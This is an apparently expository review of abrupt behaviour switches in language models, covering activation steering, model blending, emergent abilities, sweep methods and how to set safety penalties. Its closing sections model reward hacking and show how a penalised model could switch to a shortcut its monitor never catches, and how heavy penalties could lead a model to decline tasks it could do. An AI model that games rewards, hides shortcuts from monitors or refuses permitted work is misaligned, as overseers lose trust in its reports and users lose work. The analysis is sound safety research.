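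Blending two finished models could plausibly give a smooth trade-off even where training on a weighted reward would produce a jump. Exact training finds the best policy separately for each w, so it can skip every compromise in a dent of the Pareto front. Interpolation moves continuously between the parameters of two fixed models, so it may reach some of those compromises. They may be poor, as the dip in instruction accuracy shows, but some blends outperform both original models. In *MI-Distillation*, the 32-billion-parameter blend with a reasoning share of 0.8 averaged 92.9% on the mathematics benchmark, compared with 90.2% for the reasoning model and 84.5% for the instruction model.

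If A is the reference policy and B is the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β, averaging their log-probabilities for whole responses, with share s for B, gives exactly the best policy for a coefficient of β/s. Decoding-time realignment, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, approximates this one token at a time, so a developer can try many penalty strengths without retraining. If two outputs are equally likely at a coefficient of β*, they are also equally likely in the blend at s = β/β*, and the crossover there is still steep if the reference policy strongly favours the lower-scoring output.

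## Steering internal activations

A steering vector d is a model's average activation on examples that show a behaviour minus its average activation on contrasting examples. The steering strength m is the multiple of d added to the activations at one layer. A negative m pushes the model away from the behaviour. A strength of 1 moves an activation at the contrasting average to the average for the behaviour. Much larger strengths move activations further than the distance between the two averages.

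Steering strength is the control parameter that takes the least compute to sweep densely, because the model needs no retraining between settings. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested 33 strengths between −10 and 10, in steps of 0.1 from −1 to 1. They combined each strength with 25 numbers of examples in the prompt, giving 825 settings for each model and behaviour, and used 100 prompts per setting.

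### Combining steering with examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without further training. Bigelow and colleagues describe this and steering as two ways to change how strongly a model favours a concept, such as a persona. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the persona are its prior log-odds plus the evidence from the examples.

Each further example gives a model less evidence, roughly following a power law, so the total evidence from N examples is γN^(1−α), where γ and α are constants to fit. This α is not the steering strength.

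Steering enters through the prior. Suppose the log-odds are a weighted sum of the activations, with the weights pointing along d. Replacing the activations h with h + m · d then adds m times a fixed number a, whatever the prompt. With b for the log-odds without steering or examples, the full formula is

z = a · m + b + γN^(1−α).

The persona becomes the more likely behaviour when z passes zero. Setting z = 0 gives γN^(1−α) = −(a · m + b), so the threshold is

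N*(m) = [ −(a · m + b)/γ ]^(1/(1−α)).

If a · m + b is already positive, the persona is more likely even with no examples.

The table shows the probability of the persona for invented parameters a = 4, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, which give z = 4m − 6 + √N.

| Strength m | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 36 | N = 64 | Threshold N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 64 |
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 36 |
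| 0.5 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 16 |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | 4 |

A modest amount of steering can reduce the number of examples needed, from 36 at m = 0 to 16 at m = 0.5. But the table shows no abrupt changes. With 16 examples, the probability rises from 10% to 90% as m goes from −0.05 to 1.05.

Bigelow and colleagues call the line z = 0 a phase boundary and warn of "sudden and dramatic behavioral shifts" near it. In their formula, the response is logistic, so the boundary is the midpoint of a crossover whose steepness depends on a. The boundary exists even if a is small and the crossover is gradual.

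### How well the formula fits

The main tests used five sets of 1,000 statements, one each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The model had to say whether it would make each statement. "Yes" fitted the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model that always answered "Yes" would score 50%. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model.

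The formula's predictions for held-out settings had a correlation with the measured probabilities of 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The correlation with the measured thresholds N* was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The formula also worked for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98 for behaviour, although that model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

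These are impressive fits for a formula with four constants. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants separately for each model and persona, then held out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time. The correlations therefore show that the formula can fill gaps in a sweep, but not that it can predict the threshold for a new behaviour without one. The formula also describes averages over 100 prompts, which could hide sharper switches on individual prompts.

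The effect of steering was close to linear for strengths between −1 and 1 and tapered off beyond that. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logistic trend held from −3 to 3 for the first three personas, but only from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. At larger strengths the formula failed, and the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50% rather than towards 0% or 100%, even when the prompt contained many examples.

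Another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, showed no clear response to steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that it may represent the concepts non-linearly or not distinctly enough, or that their method of computing the vector may have failed. In models that did respond, steering usually worked at only one or a few layers.

### Words, concepts and loss

Taimeskhanov and colleagues start from a simplified model instead of fitting a curve. They assume that each word belongs to one concept and that training has perfectly reproduced the word frequencies in the data. Steering with strength m then adds m · M to a word's score before the scores become probabilities. M is the word's average log-probability after text that shows the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting text.

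As steering gets stronger, a word's probability rises as long as its M exceeds the probability-weighted average M. Stronger steering shifts probability towards words with high M, which raises this average. Most words therefore gain probability until the average exceeds their M, and then lose it. Only the words with the highest M keep gaining probability.

Suppose a model has three possible next words, with M equal to 3 for "joyful", 2 for "happy" and 0 for "table".

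| Strength m | "joyful" | "happy" | "table" | Joy words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 49% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | 0.05% | 99.95% |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls as steering strength increases, while the probability of the whole concept follows an S-shaped curve. This is compatible with Bigelow and colleagues' formula because the log-odds of the concept rise almost linearly in this example, by 2.2 over the first unit of strength and by about 2.7 per unit between strengths 2 and 4.

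The curve's position depends on the prompt, so a threshold measured in one setting may not hold in another. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the curve for a single context, and aims to measure how far it shifts between two deployment contexts.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that steering raises the model's average loss on its training data. When the steering strength m is near zero, the increase is proportional to m², so doubling a small m quadruples it. For very large m, they prove that the loss levels off in real transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before producing an output, so as m grows, the steering vector makes up nearly all of the rescaled activation and the output stops depending on the prompt.

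They tested these predictions on eleven models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and twelve concepts. Individual words rose and fell as predicted, and the loss was U-shaped near zero and flat at large steering strengths. The curves for whole concepts were mostly S-shaped, but some dipped before rising again. In one case, the researchers traced the dip to the language model they used as a judge, which had created a false early peak by counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as expressions of evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed most of that peak.

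Under the original instructions, the judge also had to count any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence. A model could therefore score high by adopting the concept or by only repeating related words.

### Switching or breaking down

Strong steering may change measured behaviour by damaging the model. On the persona questions, a model that answers at random scores 50%. If the undamaged model scored 2%, damage alone could raise the score to 50%, which would look like a partial switch to the persona.

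Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate the two effects by measuring two log-odds. They take a pair of valid answers to the same question, one that shows the concept, with probability P₊, and one that shows its opposite, with probability P₋. Then

preference = log [ P₊ / P₋ ] and utility = log [ (P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋) ].

Preference compares the two answers with each other, and utility compares them with everything else the model might write. Invented numbers show the difference.

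| State of the model | P₊ | P₋ | Anything else | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6% | 54% | 40% | −2.2 | 0.4 |
| Switched | 54% | 6% | 40% | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Broken down | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 0 | −5.1 |

An experimenter who looked only at the share of P₊ within the pair would see it rise from 10% to 90% after the switch and from 10% to 50% after the breakdown. Utility stays the same after the switch but collapses after the breakdown. Utility works best for short answers, because it counts a good answer in different words as a failure.

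Xu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B at the same layers as Bigelow and colleagues. Preference changed linearly at small steering strengths, then nonlinearly, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near zero steering strength and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction. A developer may therefore have to accept some loss of utility to get a large change in preference. They saw the same pattern when they scaled up changes to the models' parameters instead of their activations.

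Their explanation is that training teaches the later layers to handle only activations in a limited region. Moving too far outside it multiplies the effect of steering by a factor D(m) that shrinks towards zero:

preference = (k · m + c) · D(m) + b,

where k, c and b are constants. When D is close to 1, this is the straight line of Bigelow and colleagues. The fits explained more than 95% of the variation in most cases. However, D has three adjustable constants on each side of zero, which makes nine in all, and many other explanations could produce a curve that such a flexible formula would fit.

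### Curved representations

The region of normal activations may also be curved, so that steering in a straight line eventually leaves it. On a circle of radius 10, a step of length 1 along the tangent ends 0.05 outside the circle, but a step of length 10 ends 4.1 outside. Such curvature could explain why steering works predictably at small strengths and fails at large ones.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for curvature in activation space by dividing the length of the shortest path between two activations, through the region that the data occupy, by the straight-line distance between them. This ratio would be close to 1 in a flat region. They found many pairs with much higher ratios, and the amount of distortion differed between concepts.

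Steering along curved paths raised the probability that Llama-3.2-1B chose power-seeking answers by up to 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight-line steering. Curved steering also did better on wealth-seeking and self-awareness, but slightly worse on willingness to accept correction (17 points against 21). Results on open-ended writing were mixed. Straight-line steering raised the same model's rudeness score by 86 points out of 100, and curved steering raised it by only 26.

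Curvature is therefore a plausible explanation for some steering failures, but not a general one. Raval and colleagues tested only two models, both with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

### Measuring coherence alongside behaviour

Counting only an AI agent's requests for help can't show whether it has become more independent or stopped working. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a 35-billion-parameter agent in 50 test scenarios per setting. With a vector for autonomy at strength 2, requests for help fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, while other tool calls, such as running code or searching the web, rose from 0.30 to 2.10. The agent appears to have switched from asking for help to acting on its own. With a vector for attitude to risk, requests for help also fell, but nothing replaced them, and the agent made no tool calls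 in 70% of scenarios.

Yap also reports a "phase transition" in the agent's tendency to use tools. The unsteered agent made no tool calls in 38% of scenarios, compared with 58% at strength 2 and 26% at strength 3. At strength 3, the agent made 4.26 calls per scenario, up from 1.34, and 88% of them were web searches. The main sweep tested only strengths 1, 2 and 3, which are too few to distinguish a jump from a gradual change. Yap treats the absence of tool calls as a sign of incoherence. This is a rough measure, because even the unsteered agent often made no calls, and an agent could also repeat correctly formatted searches without making progress.

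A separate score for coherence is a better check. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compare steering methods at the same level of coherence. They search for the strengths that give a coherence score just above and just below 80, then estimate how strongly the model shows the trait at 80. For Llama-3.2-3B, the standard method, which pushes equally on every token, gave a trait score of 46, while a method that learned how strongly to steer each token scored 91. Much of the apparent conflict between behaviour and coherence therefore came from the standard method. Prompting a model to show a trait also affects tokens unequally, changing activations strongly at some and hardly at all at others.

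In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used steering to restore honesty and compassion in models instructed to be dishonest or dismissive. They kept only settings with at least 90% of the coherence of a normally instructed model. In single replies from Llama-3.3-70B, steering every token equally and two selective methods all restored much of the lost honesty and compassion. Over several turns of conversation, steering every token equally made the model highly repetitive, while the selective methods caused much less repetition. A steering strength that passes a coherence check on single replies can therefore still be too high for a long conversation.

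## Finding a threshold and checking that it is real

Few of the sweeps described so far had settings close enough together, or enough repeated runs, to distinguish a jump from a steep crossover. An experimenter who wants to do better can work in this order:

1. Measure behaviour on a coarse grid that covers the whole range of the control parameter.
2. Add settings between the neighbours whose outputs differ most, and repeat.
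3. Near the change, train several models at each setting with different *seeds*, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.
4. Keep training one model while raising the control parameter in stages, then lower it again.
5. Predict behaviour at untested settings, then test them.

Steering and blending need no retraining, so for a given model or pair of models the third and fourth steps are unnecessary.

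### Closing in on the change

If behaviour differs at the two ends of an interval, an experimenter can test the midpoint, keep the half whose ends still differ, and repeat. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten tests narrow the interval to 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. An even grid that fine would need about 1,000 tests.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used this method to find the first of each model's 154 saved training checkpoints at which the model's most likely next word was correct. Halving finds it in at most eight tests. The method assumes that a model never loses the ability once it has gained it, which they checked and found to be true.

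The coarse grid comes first because halving fails when there are several thresholds. Suppose a model refuses a request when c is between 0.2 and 0.4 and again above 0.7. The search starts with compliance at 0 and refusal at 1, finds compliance at 0.5, and closes in on 0.7 without testing any value between 0 and 0.5, where the other two thresholds are. If the model refused only between 0.2 and 0.4, the two ends would match and the search could not start.

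The other problem is that noise can send the search into the wrong half. If each of ten tests has a 10% chance of doing this, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Taking the majority of five repeats at each step raises this to 92%. But errors become more likely as the search approaches the midpoint of a crossover. If the log-odds of refusal are 40 · (c − 0.5), the refusal rate at c = 0.501 is 51%, and distinguishing that from 50% takes about 10,000 samples. Fitting a logistic curve to the results at all settings uses samples more efficiently.

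Halving is also slow when every test is a training run, because each run has to finish before the next can start. Nine parallel runs divide an interval into ten parts, so three rounds reach a precision of 0.001. This takes 27 runs, compared with ten for halving, but less than a third of the time.

No sweep can prove that a change is a true jump. If the refusal rate goes from 2% to 98% between neighbouring settings 0.001 apart, the slope k of the log-odds must be at least about 8,000, but it could still be finite. An experimenter can, however, show that a change is a crossover by finding settings with intermediate rates that recur across repeated runs.

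### How many samples rule out a rare behaviour

If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of its answers, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent answers is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. Concluding with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 answers with no misbehaviour, or about 4,700 if one of them shows it.

These figures apply to one setting. An experimenter who tests 20 settings and wants a 95% chance that all the bounds hold needs about 6,000 clean samples at each setting, or 120,000 in total.

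The samples must also resemble real use. A hundred answers to each of 30 prompts make 3,000 samples, but they are little help in finding behaviour that appears only on other prompts, such as sea-related questions put to models trained on harmful fish recipes. Samples from one trained model also don't show how other training runs at the same setting would turn out. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs go wrong takes 59 runs without a failure, which few developers can afford for a large model.

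Extrapolation can reduce the number of samples needed. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Jones and colleagues that estimates how likely each query in a small sample is to elicit a harmful answer. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so the method can forecast the risk for a set of queries up to about 1,000 times larger. However, the forecast is for the same model, and it could be useless for a model trained at a neighbouring setting if a threshold lies between the two.

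### Comparing whole distributions of outputs

An experimenter who counts only refusals will miss a switch in something else, such as tone or the use of tools. A more general approach compares everything the model writes at neighbouring settings. For each candidate threshold, the experimenter pools the outputs from a few settings on either side, then asks how well an ideal classifier could tell which side an output came from. If q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct side, the distance is the average of

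2q − 1.

The distance between the two pools is 0 when they are indistinguishable and 1 when they have nothing in common. A peak in this distance marks a possible threshold.

For a model that only refuses or complies, a rise in refusals from 2% to 98% gives a distance of 0.92, and a rise from 40% to 60% gives 0.04. If a behaviour becomes a hundred times as common, rising from 0.01% to 1%, the distance is only about 0.005. The method is therefore good at finding unexpected changes in common behaviour, but it cannot replace targeted tests for rare, dangerous behaviour.

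When the settings are very close together, this distance and many others become proportional to the square of the spacing, multiplied by the *Fisher information*:

F(c) = Σ π(y | c) · [∂ log π(y | c)/∂c]², summed over all outputs y.

Fisher information measures how sensitive the whole distribution is to the control parameter. For two behaviours whose log-odds are k · (c − c₀), it equals k² · p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. With k = 40, it is 400 at the threshold and 28 at a distance of 0.1 from it. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, the Fisher information with respect to β is Var(r)/β⁴. If training has come close to that policy, an experimenter can estimate its sensitivity to β from the variance of rewards in a single run.

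Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues applied such distances to language models in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*. In one test, they varied the number T in the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" and generated more than 10,000 short outputs for each value. The distance peaked at 42 for an instruction-tuned Mistral model and a chat-tuned Llama 3 model. It stayed flat for models without such tuning, which suggests they did not compare the numbers.

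Another peak probably just reflects how the tokeniser splits text into tokens. When the prompt was just a number, every Pythia model tested had a peak between 2020 and 2021, and Pythia's tokeniser encodes most numbers up to 2020 as one token and larger ones as two. Arnold and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature of a small Pythia model and found a peak at about 0.02 as well as the crossover near 0.5. A basic model that picks words by their overall frequency also showed a crossover like the one near 0.5, so this change does not require interaction between words.

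They also compared checkpoints from Pythia's training. Several sharp peaks came from single checkpoints where the outputs changed a lot and then almost fully reverted. Pooling six checkpoints on each side made the distance less sensitive to these outliers. Another check is to compare the checkpoints immediately before and after a suspected outlier, because those two would differ if the transition were lasting.

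### Steps that come from the measurement

Scoring rules can make gradual improvement look like a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and for each token the model chooses between two candidates, giving the correct one the same probability every time.

| Probability of each correct token | Whole answer correct, sampling | Whole answer correct, always taking the likelier token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.01% | 0% |
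| 0.49 | 0.08% | 0% |
| 0.51 | 0.12% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 100% |

The underlying probability is the same in both columns. With sampling, the score stays near zero for a long stretch and then climbs steeply, because all ten tokens have to be right. Always taking the likelier token instead produces a perfect step at 0.5.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues used this kind of argument against claims that language models suddenly gain abilities at certain sizes, attributing many of these *emergent abilities* to all-or-nothing scores. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some cases, but cite later studies that found sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues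 themselves found that improvements remained abrupt on 8% of the tests with the most abrupt improvements in a large benchmark collection.

Baherwani and colleagues defined success by the most likely token, which guarantees a step. But the probability of the correct token also jumped between consecutive checkpoints. They then copied attention patterns, which determine how a model draws on earlier words, from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. This recovered most of the improvement. An intervention like this is stronger evidence of an internal change than any plot of scores, although the change need not be sudden. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which many components changed gradually and only their combined effect was sharp.

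Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trace an abrupt change to a different step in the calculation, the softmax, which turns a language model's raw score for each token, or *logit*, into a probability. They fine-tuned small models on ten sentences whose correct last word has a close competitor, such as "longing" and "yearning". After every training step, they calculated a score that combines the words' probabilities with the similarity of their internal representations. In SmolLM-360M, the score for "longing" barely moved at first and then rose by 0.69 in the ninth step, while the measured gap between the two words' logits grew by only 0.009. They conclude that the logits changed smoothly and that the jump appeared only in the softmax.

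The softmax cannot magnify a change that much. A probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in its log-odds, so a change of 0.009 could move it by about 0.002. Yet the reported probability of "longing" rose from about 50% to 95%, which requires its log-odds against all other words to rise by 2.9. The measured gap leaves out the other words and the lengths of the vectors that represent words, which also affect the logits. The reported score after the jump, 0.95, also exceeds the maximum of about 0.53 that its definition allows for this pair of words. The model may well have changed a lot in that one step.

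They also repeated the experiment with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model, and kept the word representations frozen. The number of sentences with sharp jumps fell from nine to zero in SmolLM-360M and from ten to zero in GPT-2-medium, but stayed at ten in LLaMA-3.2-1B, for reasons they could not identify. Jumps also appeared with LoRA in Pythia-70M. A sudden rearrangement of the word representations therefore can't be the cause in LLaMA-3.2-1B or Pythia-70M. Slower learning could explain why the jumps vanished in the other two models, since LoRA moved SmolLM-360M's logits about 35 times more slowly than full fine-tuning did at the same learning rate.

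The general point about measurement still holds despite these problems, because a logistic curve can make a steady change over many steps or settings look abrupt. But the abrupt change still matters to users. If a small adjustment raises an assistant's refusal rate from 2% to 98%, users suddenly get almost no answers, whether or not the log-odds moved smoothly. And if the deployed system always picks the most likely token, the step in its output is real. The underlying smooth quantity is useful mainly for prediction, since an experimenter can extend a straight line in log-odds to estimate where the crossover will come.

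### When runs at one setting split into two groups

Averaging over runs can create the opposite illusion, a smooth curve that describes no individual model. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each of several mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions. They first reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values so that the copies would differ.

When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored close to 0% on a multiple-choice test because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one group near 0% and another at or above 25%, the score for random guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The average score at the 10% setting would fall between the two groups and make the skill look half learned.

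All-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. It remained when Zhao and colleagues used the loss, a continuous measure, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the copies formed a single group (p < 0.001). In some cases the loss showed separate groups that were not visible in the accuracy scores.

The same pattern appeared in small models trained to add long numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained one model per size would see a sharp threshold, but it could appear at a different size with other seeds.

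Resetting whole layers disturbs a model more than changing the seed does, so ordinary runs might split less often. Still, Baherwani and colleagues found a similar split among models with ordinary seeds. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, some of their smallest models succeeded and others never did, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded. Both studies measured abilities, and neither varied the weight of a reward or a penalty.

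Results from only a few seeds can easily mislead. If 20% of runs at a setting go wrong, three runs will all look fine 51% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Experimenters should plot every run as a separate point, especially near a suspected threshold, because an average refusal rate of 50% could come from ten models that each refuse half the time, or from five that always refuse and five that never do.

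### Sweeping both ways and predicting new results

When an experimenter raises the control parameter in stages and then lowers it, a gap between the two thresholds may come from real hysteresis or only from lag. With longer waits at each stage, a gap caused by lag shrinks towards zero, while one caused by two stable outcomes levels off, as it does between penalties of 0.25 and 0.74 in the perceptron model. With enough noise, though, a model can occasionally cross from one stable outcome to the other, so even real hysteresis may fade over very long runs. Training fresh models at values inside the gap gives further evidence by showing which outcome they reach without the earlier history.

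Writing down a predicted threshold before measuring it is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing results. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni did this for the learning rate at which the correct word would overtake its competitor under LoRA. They calibrated a formula on three models, applied it to a fourth, GPT-Neo-125M, and then ran the sweep. The formula gave a threshold of 5.71 × 10⁻⁵ for the product of learning rate and word similarity, and the measured value was 5.83 × 10⁻⁵, a difference of 2.1%.

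This is the right kind of test, but such a close match probably involved luck. The calibration constant was the average of 0.90, 1.37 and 2.83. Used separately, these values would have given predictions from 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 10.8 × 10⁻⁵.

A predicted threshold also applies only to a particular training setup. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled attempts are hacks. The starting model alone was not enough to predict the onset, because changing the order of the training tasks, the number of attempts per task or the learning rate could greatly change how hacking developed.

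Definitions based on a first crossing also need large samples. If onset is the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks, a model whose true hacking rate stays at 40% has a 28% chance of meeting that definition at each step when the experimenter samples 16 attempts. The experimenter would then record an onset within five steps in about four runs out of five, although the true rate never reaches half.

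### Warning signs before a switch

Developers would like to know when a switch is coming. *Learning from the past* (2024) recounts that Scheffer and colleagues proposed two general warning signs in 2009: rising variance and rising *lag-1 autocorrelation*, which is the correlation between each measurement and the one before it.

Both come from *critical slowing down*. When a stable state is about to disappear, the system returns to it more and more slowly after small disturbances, so the effects of successive disturbances build up. In a simple model, the distance x from the stable state shrinks to a fraction a of itself at each step, and random noise with variance σ² is added:

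next x = a · x + noise.

The lag-1 autocorrelation is then a, and the variance of x is σ²/(1 − a²).

| a | Steps to recover halfway | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 σ² |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 σ² |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 σ² |

Patel and colleagues found that their perceptron learners' settling time grew as a power law near the critical penalty. In a sweep, training times that lengthen from one setting to the next could therefore be a warning sign of a threshold.

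The theory applies only when the current state gradually loses its stability, disturbances are small, and the control parameter changes slowly compared with the system's recovery. One policy can overtake another as the best without either becoming unstable first. Noise can also push a system from one stable state to another while both remain stable. *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression* (2015) studies switches of this kind and repeats an earlier caution that the warning signs "are not a panacea".

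The warning signs can also change in the opposite direction from usual. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes systems in which the region around the stable state narrows before a switch. Recovery then gets faster, and variance and autocorrelation fall.

Detecting a trend also takes many measurements. *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks* (2022) calculated the warning signs from 250 measurements at each value of a control parameter, then tested whether the signs rose as the parameter approached a switch. Because its networks could switch several times, it looked for trends only within stable stretches containing at least 15 parameter values. Most of the training sweeps in earlier sections had fewer than 15 values in total.

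There is little evidence from AI training. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all demonstrations of early warning are retrospective: after training ends, researchers find out what changed, then look for signs of it in earlier checkpoints. They also cite a 2026 model that predicts future reward hacking from signs such as the reward model's uncertainty, the policy's drift and the variety of its outputs. Given one case that leads to hacking and one that does not, it ranks the first as riskier about 82% of the time. That is much better than chance, but a developer relying on it would still miss cases or get false alarms.

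The blog post *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that rising autocorrelation in the hacking rate predicted the onset of hacking with "100% precision", 700 to 2,800 steps in advance. Precision does not account for missed onsets, and the post's results show that the method missed two of the three onsets under the most common form of training, which rewards only final answers. The method predicted six of the eight onsets overall, and six correct warnings out of six are compatible with a true precision as low as 61%. The post places the onsets between steps 1,100 and 8,000, but the only training run it identifies as real in that study lasted 50 steps and used one seed, so its data do not support the claim.

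## Choosing safety settings when behaviour may switch

Suppose a model can earn 0.2 more reward on a coding task by taking a shortcut than by solving it honestly. A monitor catches the shortcut half the time, and each catch subtracts a penalty λ from the reward. Compared with honest work, the shortcut is worth

0.2 − 0.5λ

on average, so honesty is better once λ exceeds 0.4. In general, the threshold is g/p, where g is the shortcut's gain and p is the chance of catching it. A developer who sets λ to 0.5 seems to have some room to spare.

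Suppose a stronger model finds a shortcut that gains 0.3. The threshold rises to 0.6, so the setting of 0.5 no longer works, even though the penalty and the monitor have not changed.

A shortcut that the monitor never catches causes a worse problem. If the original model also has a hidden shortcut worth 0.15, the open shortcut is better only while λ is below 0.1. Above that, the best policy switches to the hidden shortcut, and no penalty makes the best policy honest.

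| Penalty λ | Open shortcut, gain 0.2 | Open shortcut, gain 0.3 | Hidden shortcut | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |

When λ rises above 0.1 in the original model, the share of tasks that the monitor flags drops from 50% to zero, but the model still takes a shortcut on every task. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar but milder effect. A drop in detected misconduct is therefore not enough to show that a penalty works. Developers also need a check that isn't used in training, such as having experts inspect a random sample of solutions.

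### How much margin to leave

A safety margin has to cover changes in both the shortcut's gain, g, and the monitor's catch rate, p. If g rose by 50% and p fell by a third with the next model, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.9. New training data can change the threshold as much as a new model can, because shortcuts may be more valuable or harder to detect on the new tasks.

A very high penalty can make the model decline tasks it could have done honestly. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions, and the model can decline a task for 0.1 less reward than honest work earns before penalties. Leaving the hidden shortcut aside, honest work is best only when λ is between 0.44 and 2. Below that range the model takes the open shortcut, and above it the model declines the task. A setting of 0.9 is about twice the lower limit and half the upper one. If the monitor wrongly flagged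 20% of honest solutions, no value of λ would make honest work best, and the developer would have to improve the monitor.

Steering strength needs a margin too, because its threshold depends on the prompt. In the earlier invented example, the log-odds of a persona were 4m − 6 + √N, where m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt. With no steering and no examples, the persona's probability is 0.2%. With 64 examples, keeping it at 1% requires a strength of −1.65. For some personas, the formula no longer fit real models by a strength of 1.5, so steering alone may not keep the probability that low. Developers should choose the strength using the longest and most adverse prompts they expect, and check coherence over whole conversations.

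All of this advice about margins is inferred from simple models. It does not come from experiments that compared margins in language-model training.

### More randomness or a stronger KL penalty

In the penalty example, the entropy bonus that Xu analysed turns the abrupt switch into a gradual crossover. The log-odds of choosing the open shortcut over honest work become (g − 0.5λ)/τ, where τ is the weight on entropy. The table gives the shortcut rate at λ = 0.5, again without the hidden shortcut.

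| Weight on entropy τ | Gain 0.2 | Gain 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 27% | 73% |

The larger bonus makes the switch more gradual, but the model now takes the shortcut on 27% of tasks even when honesty is better. Reducing this to 1% would take a penalty of 0.86, so extra randomness requires a larger margin.

A KL penalty can do better if the reference policy is mostly honest. Suppose the reference policy takes the open shortcut 2% of the time. With β = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the trained policy takes it 0.7% of the time if the shortcut gains 0.2, and about 5% of the time if it gains 0.3. The penalty also suppresses the hidden shortcut. If that shortcut is a thousandth as common as honest work in the reference policy, honest work remains more likely as long as β is above 0.022. But the penalty would equally suppress a better honest method that gains 0.15 and starts out just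 as rare.

Tests of KL penalties have had mixed results. Fu and colleagues reduced reward hacking by raising the penalty's coefficient, β, tenfold. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) added a KL penalty with β = 0.001 when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on answers from outdated copies of itself. Training still collapsed, and the model's best accuracy was lower than without the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that a small penalty made collapse less severe when training an agent called TMax but lowered its reward, so the final recipe had none. Lambert also reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi had dropped the penalty by 2026. The TMax and *Stable Asynchrony* results concern unstable training, so they provide little evidence on whether a KL penalty prevents deliberate shortcuts.

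### Fixing a limit instead of a weight

Instead of choosing λ, a developer can choose the highest acceptable average cost d and let training adjust λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d)),

where C is the measured average cost and η is a step size. Safe RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes, sets its objective in terms of a limit. It maximises a helpfulness score while keeping the average of a separate harmfulness score below a limit.

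If the developer set a limit on flagged shortcuts, λ would rise automatically from about 0.4 to about 0.6 when the stronger model arrived. But if the hidden shortcut is available, the model meets the limit by switching to it once λ passes 0.1, because the limit covers only what the developer can measure.

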